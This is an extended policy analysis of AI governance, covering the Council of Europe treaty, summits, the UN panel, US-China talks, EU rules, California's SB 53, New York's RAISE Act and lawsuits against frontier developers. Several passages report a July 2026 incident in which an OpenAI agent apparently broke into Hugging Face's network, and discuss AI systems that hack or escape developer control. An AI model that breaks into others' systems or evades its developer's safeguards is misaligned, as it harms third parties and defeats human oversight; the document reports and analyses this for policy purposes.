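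The treaty is a compromise. Its duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each country must declare whether it will apply the same duties or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", so a country could choose much lighter rules for its AI laboratories. The treaty also doesn't cover national defence, and it lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security.

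Countries with little compute got a treaty that places binding duties on the governments that ratify it, including a duty to provide remedies when AI violates human rights, but they got no power over American developers. The EU lost little at home, because its AI Act already covered private companies.

Krasner's theory explains this well. The Europeans could have written a stricter treaty without the United States, but they seem to have preferred a weaker one that it might join. The United States signed in September 2024, although signing does not oblige it to ratify. It is much less clear that its compute gave it leverage. Europeans would have wanted the United States in a human rights treaty anyway, and Britain, Canada and Japan, which have far less compute, took the same side.

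### Refusing to sign in Paris

The United States and China both signed a joint declaration on safety at the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government gave different reasons, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough about national security.

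The statement was not binding, so the American refusal to sign it did not stop any rule from taking effect. The refusal did show that the country with the most compute could not dictate the text and did not need to. Britain has less compute, so it can't have refused from the same position of strength. It may have shared some of the American objections or wanted to stay close to the United States.

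Countries with little compute got a promise to reduce digital divides. They also got a new foundation, Current AI, with initial commitments of $400 million for AI in the public interest, equal to about 0.04% of the nearly $1 trillion that companies now spend each year on AI chips and data centres.

### One country, one vote

The UN General Assembly gives every country the same vote, which makes it a poor place for a state to use an advantage in compute. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

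China had long argued for a central UN role in governing AI, which the Trump administration opposed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the UN General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

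This was a clear defeat for the United States, and it is evidence against the simple claim that the state with the most compute decides which institutions exist. But the United States lost little. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and neither body deals with military AI or can give developers orders. The panel also can't inspect unreleased models, so its scientists may depend on developers for some of the most important evidence, much as national testing institutes do.

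Smaller countries gained places on the panel and a regular forum in which to ask for training, technology and money. The two states that hold the most compute took opposite sides, so China got an institution it wanted partly because it agreed with the majority. The vote alone can't show whether China influenced that majority.

### Three summits, two accounts

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments reported progress on AI but described it differently.

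After the May meeting, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that nobody signed anything on AI.

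Trump and Xi took different public positions on AI in September. Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always be under human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). China also objected to American chip controls.

The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, but the Chinese one still uses "AI". The difference has no practical effect, but it shows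 that one government's list of agreements is poor evidence of what the other accepted.

The accounts differed more in November. The leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

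| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Mainly trade and strategic stability | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue" in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |

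The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for human control but no military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work. A person who approves 500 targets an hour has about seven seconds for each, and a government could still claim that a human was involved.

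On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The results of the summits were consistent with that position, since the United States got the incident channel that Bessent had worked for and accepted no published limit on American developers. China got the talks, but the United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

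That is roughly what Krasner would expect from two states of unequal strength. But China may not have wanted binding limits either. A government that doesn't expect the United States to accept restrictions gives up little by calling for human control, and Xi may have been closer to Trump's position in private than in public.

The owners of compute were close to these talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, were expected at Xi's state dinner in September, and Stan reports that the same group had been in Beijing in May. Like the congressional aides' trip to Austin, this is evidence of access but not of influence.

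Other countries did not take part in the summits, though they gained something from the rivalry. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. At Shenzhen, Xi promised $20 million for regional cooperation in areas including digital technology and clean energy. Even if all of it were spent on compute at $2.50 per chip-hour, it would buy 8 million chip-hours, a ninth of what a training run at California's threshold needs.

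### Europe's rules without Europe's compute

The EU's customers and its officials' capacity to enforce the law explain its power to make AI rules much better than its data centres do. European companies ran only six of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, yet the AI Act applies to American models sold in Europe, and the AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Evidence for the Brussels effect outside Europe is weaker. According to the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*, European standards can spread when companies choose to apply them elsewhere or when foreign governments copy them. South Korea's AI law regulates AI according to risk, as the EU's does, but the Korean government set its compute threshold for safety duties at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California and New York also chose 10^26. Colorado replaced its broader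 AI law before the original took effect.

Companies' own choices are harder to observe. A developer usually tests a model once, so tests that the EU requires may benefit users everywhere. But many developers tested their models before the AI Act required it, so to show that the EU caused this benefit, a researcher would need to find tests that a developer added because of the Act and then used to make the model safer outside Europe.

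*Programmable Sovereignty* makes the best argument that the EU still needs compute. Whoever controls the compute and models may disregard another country's rules when they matter most, unless that country has an alternative. Suppose that banning a model would cost its developer $5 billion a year in profit and European users $20 billion. The Commission would hesitate to ban it, and the developer would know that. If European users could switch to a local model and lose only $2 billion, the threat of a ban would be much more credible. *Programmable Sovereignty* therefore recommends that countries pool enough compute to make their rules credible, without trying to match the United States or China.

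Compute gives the US government power over whether Europeans can use American AI models. In June 2026, it issued a directive that barred foreigners, including Europeans, from two of Anthropic's models. The EU's large market gives it power over products that companies want to sell there, so it can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't make the US government allow one in. That market power also gives the EU no say in how the American and Chinese armed forces use AI.

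### Whether the leading states must agree first

Defenders of the two-country talks can argue that no limit on AI would work without the United States and China. If countries holding 5% of the world's compute agreed to halve what they use for training, the total would fall by at most 2.5%. The same promise from the countries holding the other 95% could reduce it by almost half. Drezner wrote in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007) that agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global governance. China's foreign ministry made a similar argument in May, when it said the two leading AI powers should work together for the whole world's benefit.

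The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the idea that states holding a technology shape the rules for it. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including a fixed term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one and a promise by all parties to negotiate on disarmament, though the nuclear powers have still not disarmed. The superpowers' agreement made the treaty possible, but other countries could bargain because the treaty needed their signatures.

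Most countries would have less leverage over a limit on frontier training, since they have no large training runs to give up. A few have much more. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, which manufactures those chips. Like the countries in Krasner's radio case, both could disrupt what stronger states want to do.

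The argument that the United States and China must agree first is convincing for a limit on training, but they may choose a limit that serves only themselves. They could warn each other about dangerous incidents without warning a third country whose hospitals were affected. They might also stop competing for other countries' support, which would give China less reason to offer partnerships and technology. So far they have published no limit on AI development. If they do agree on one, other countries should check whether it restricts American and Chinese laboratories or only those trying to catch up.

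## Whether laws bind the firms that helped write them

Under California's SB 53, a developer can publish a safety plan, follow it and still train any model it likes. Critics therefore suspect that such laws mainly make the largest AI companies look responsible. The historian E. P. Thompson studied a far harsher case of powerful people writing law for themselves, and concluded that their laws could still restrain them.

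### Why rulers sometimes obey their own laws

Thompson's *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is a history of the Black Act of 1723, with which the British Parliament extended the death penalty to deer stealing and tree cutting. Landowners had been taking over common land where villagers used to hunt, graze animals and dig turf. Villagers who carried on, some with blackened faces as a disguise, could now be hanged. Thompson was a Marxist, but he only partly agreed with the conclusion many other Marxists would have drawn, that law is simply a weapon of the ruling class.

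*An Unqualified Human Good* (Cole, 2001) sets out Thompson's reasoning. Law is useful to rulers because people accept it more readily than force. But people accept it only while it looks just, and it won't look just for long if the rulers win every case. Courts therefore have to follow legal rules even when the result is inconvenient for the rulers, who become "prisoners of their own rhetoric". According to Thompson, Britain's rulers could have thrown out legal procedure around 1800 to crush Thomas Paine and the radical press, but they gave way to the law instead.

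Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, argued in an 1890 letter, *Engels to Conrad Schmidt*, that once a society has professional lawyers, its law must be "consistent in itself". The more consistent the law becomes, he wrote, the less faithfully it reflects economic power. He still thought economic forces were by far the strongest.

Engels's point applies to the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. A state that prosecutes teenagers for hacking would look inconsistent if it ignored a company whose model did the same thing. OpenAI didn't write the laws on hacking, and lobbying over SB 53 doesn't exempt it from them.

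The legal historian Morton Horwitz (1977) accepted in *The Rule of Law* that law restrains power, but he objected that it also prevents the benevolent use of power, and that equal procedures help whoever is rich and shrewd enough to exploit them. A lawsuit that costs each side $20 million would take 0.04% of a company's $50 billion annual revenue, but could take a small charity's whole budget.

Another critic, Adrian Merritt, argued that occasional victories for the weak help keep an unequal system in place. This is hard to refute, because both a victory and a defeat for the powerful would support it. The size of the defeats is more informative. If Thompson is right, the law should sometimes make owners of compute give up something they badly want to keep, whereas if Merritt is right, their losses should mostly be small.

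### Two bills in California and two versions in New York

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the first American bill to put binding safety duties on frontier developers. A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, which they did in 2026.

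| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Much the same as SB 53 |
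| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Liability | State could sue over harm and seek damages | No new liability for harm | State could seek fines and court orders | State can seek fines |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
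| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and some advisers | Protects employees who work on catastrophic risk | No new protection | No new protection |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important difference is the ban on releasing dangerous models in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, which would have let a court decide that a developer had taken an unreasonable risk. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it manages risk and to do what it has promised, but lets it decide how much risk is acceptable. According to the California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures.

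SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on the companies that own the hardware. Anyone running a large computing cluster would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' training. SB 53 has no similar requirements, so it doesn't regulate cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle unless they also develop frontier models.

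Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Late amendments also made the whistleblower clause cover fewer employees (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The clause may not protect an engineer who discovers a danger by accident, though California's general whistleblower law still could.

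There were public-interest arguments for a milder law. SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care" when nobody had agreed what that meant for a frontier model, and academics who release models openly worried about what others might do with them. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 partly follows. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving developers room to experiment.

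### What the owners asked for

| Owner | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before the final vote | Welcomed the signed version |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Opposed it, then welcomed it once signed | Welcomed the signed version |
| Google | Opposed it | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it | No prominent position of its own |
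| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step once signed | An alliance it belongs to called the passed version unworkable |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | No prominent position | No prominent position |

Nearly every owner that took a position preferred the signed laws to the stricter texts. This shows that these owners got an outcome they preferred, but it is little evidence that they influenced it.

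Measuring OpenAI's influence on New York's law requires evidence of what the state would have done without the company. In an example with invented numbers on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, SB 1047 is at 8, the RAISE Act as passed is at 6, and both signed laws are at 4. OpenAI's ideal is 2 and Anthropic's is 4. If New York would have kept its rule at 6 without OpenAI, OpenAI's influence was |6 − 2| − |4 − 2| = 2. If Hochul would have insisted on California's approach anyway, it was zero.

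For Anthropic and SB 53, even the direction is uncertain:

| What California would have done without Anthropic | Anthropic's influence | Effect on the law |
|---|---|---|
| Passed a rule at 6 | \|6 − 4\| − \|4 − 4\| = 2 | Weaker |
| Passed the same rule | \|4 − 4\| − \|4 − 4\| = 0 | None |
| Passed nothing | \|0 − 4\| − \|4 − 4\| = 4 | Stricter |

Anthropic announced its endorsement on 8 September 2025, a few days after the last major amendments, so the endorsement itself can't have caused them, though private conversations could have. The endorsement may also have made it easier for Newsom to sign a law that much of the industry disliked, but he had already committed to the experts' approach.

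The case that industry influenced the law is stronger in New York. Both houses had passed the stricter text, which makes it a more believable baseline (R0) than a draft would be, and the changes came after months of lobbying. But the changes could also reflect the governor's own objections, which are an ordinary part of lawmaking.

### How large the fines are

OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year. A company of that size could face these maximum fines:

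| Law | Largest fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI law | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 0.00004% |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act as signed and amended | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million, then $30 million | 0.02%, then 0.06% |
| SB 1047, for a $180 million training run | $18 million, then $54 million | 0.04%, then 0.1% |
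| US export controls, for an illegal sale of $100 million | $200 million, twice the value of the sale | 0.4% |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | $3.5 billion | 7% |

The company earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes, and $1.5 billion in 11 days. New York cut its fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but neither amount would trouble a company this large. Dropping the ban on unreasonable risk probably mattered much more.

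If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company that thought only about fines would rather pay a $1 million fine in California than comply, even if it were certain to be caught. In Europe, a 1% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $15 million, so complying is cheaper. The EU can also order a model off the market, which could cost far more than the fine.

Older laws unrelated to AI safety can be expensive too. A federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of pirating their books (Law360, *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). The settlement is 1,500 times SB 53's largest fine for one violation.

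### Why published promises may matter more

SB 53 forbids developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. The main developers had published frameworks voluntarily before the law took effect. A company could abandon a voluntary promise quietly, but now it has to publish any important change and give its reasons.

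Under other laws, state attorneys general can also treat a broken promise as consumer deception, and shareholders can sue if a listed company misled them. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) describes how close together these two risks can arise. If news of a broken safety promise took 1% off the value of a trillion-dollar company, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, or 10,000 times the $1 million fine.

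In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The group could check the release against the framework only because it had been published, but OpenAI had itself written the ambiguous wording it used in its defence.

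The main weakness of disclosure is that a developer that promises less has less to break, so a law that enforces promises may encourage vague ones. Checking whether developers keep their promises is also difficult. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

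### What the first year of SB 53 looked like

Nobody outside the government can say how many incidents developers have reported, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and the state won't start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. Secrecy may encourage developers to report honestly, but it also keeps the public from seeing whether the law works.

SB 53 didn't cover the best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), which also reports that Wiener thought choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. The second category covers an agent that escapes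 a test only if the agent deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which would be hard to prove about a break-in that injured nobody.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta nonetheless opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had issued a subpoena over the same incident weeks earlier. The Federal Trade Commission sent legal demands for safety documents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and the EU's AI Office has questioned both companies.

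Florida has gone furthest, suing OpenAI in June under the state's consumer protection law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state also alleges public nuisance, a harm to the community's health or comfort. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report, says the request was still pending in mid-November. It also says eight more states sued OpenAI in October, partly to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values.

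After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. If the request caused the pause, an old consumer law achieved more than any frontier AI law has. But OpenAI had another reason to pause, since its own agent had just attacked someone else's network.

Legislators wrote consumer protection and hacking laws long before frontier developers existed, so the developers could not have influenced them. This supports Dickinson's preference for general law and Engels's point about consistency. It also means that the frontier laws have provided little evidence for Thompson's argument. New York's law can't provide any yet, because it takes effect in January 2027.

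Owners also challenge laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued over a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what data they train on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment restricts, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. If courts accepted the speech argument, developers could try it against SB 53, although that law lets them leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

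### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. They rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice.

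Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

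They also allege public nuisance.

First the nonprofits must show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have needed to show that they lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to deal with a harmful practice, provided it didn't spend them only on the lawsuit. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), so they have a reasonable chance of getting past this stage.

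The claim about hacking is the easiest to support, because existing law already forbids breaking into computers. But the companies will say they didn't intend the break-ins, and a judge who disagreed could order safer testing without stopping development. No California law bans superintelligence, so the claim about superintelligence depends on persuading a judge that building it is unfair or a nuisance. Californian courts can also decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, such as whether to halt an industry.

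SB 53 could help the defendants. Under a 1999 ruling, plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The defendants might argue that California considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure, not to forbid development. But the court held in the same ruling that failing to forbid something doesn't amount to permitting it. If a court accepted the defendants' argument anyway, its decision would give Horwitz a very good example of a legal limit that protects the powerful.

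The plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' statements, quoting Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This is almost literally Thompson's argument, since public warnings that made the companies look responsible have become evidence against them. Using the warnings this way might also lead executives to stop giving them.

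A freeze is very unlikely, though a narrower order about testing is more plausible. If the case survives the first motions, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about what the companies knew. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competition law may therefore discourage the companies from jointly doing part of what the nonprofits want.

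### Cover for the owners or a first limit

One reading of SB 53 is that it mainly gives the largest companies it regulates a good reputation. Its fines are tiny, its incident reports are secret and it missed the most serious incident of its first year. Companies can also point to it when they ask Congress for a similar federal law that overrides state laws.

Some of the experts behind this approach now work for the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised a later study of how to implement SB 53, has joined OpenAI. Their moves don't show that the companies influenced their earlier work. Another contributor joined the California office that receives the incident reports, which may make the law easier to enforce.

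*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends the other reading, calling SB 53 a "critical first step" whose purpose is to produce evidence for better laws. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may act too late if they wait, so making developers disclose what they know is a sensible way to begin. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws.

The two readings differ most on what California would have done without SB 53. The law may have protected the owners if the state would otherwise have passed a stricter one, but if it would have passed nothing, the public gained a little. Newsom's veto makes a stricter law in 2025 look unlikely, though a somewhat stronger version of SB 53 might have been possible, since legislators had already drafted one.

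Events since the Hugging Face incident favour the second reading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI made this request in August, a year after opposing SB 53. Because SB 53 was already law, legislators could respond to its embarrassing failure to cover the incident by amending it. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have wanted to influence an amendment it expected anyway.

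California lawmakers have since proposed going further than the audit clause they dropped in 2025. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a proposal to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a different governor will decide whether to sign it. If the auditors get the power to delay a release, a law that began with the developers' own promises will limit what they can do. If the final text instead lets each developer choose its auditor and keep the findings secret, there will be a much stronger case that the law does little to bind them.
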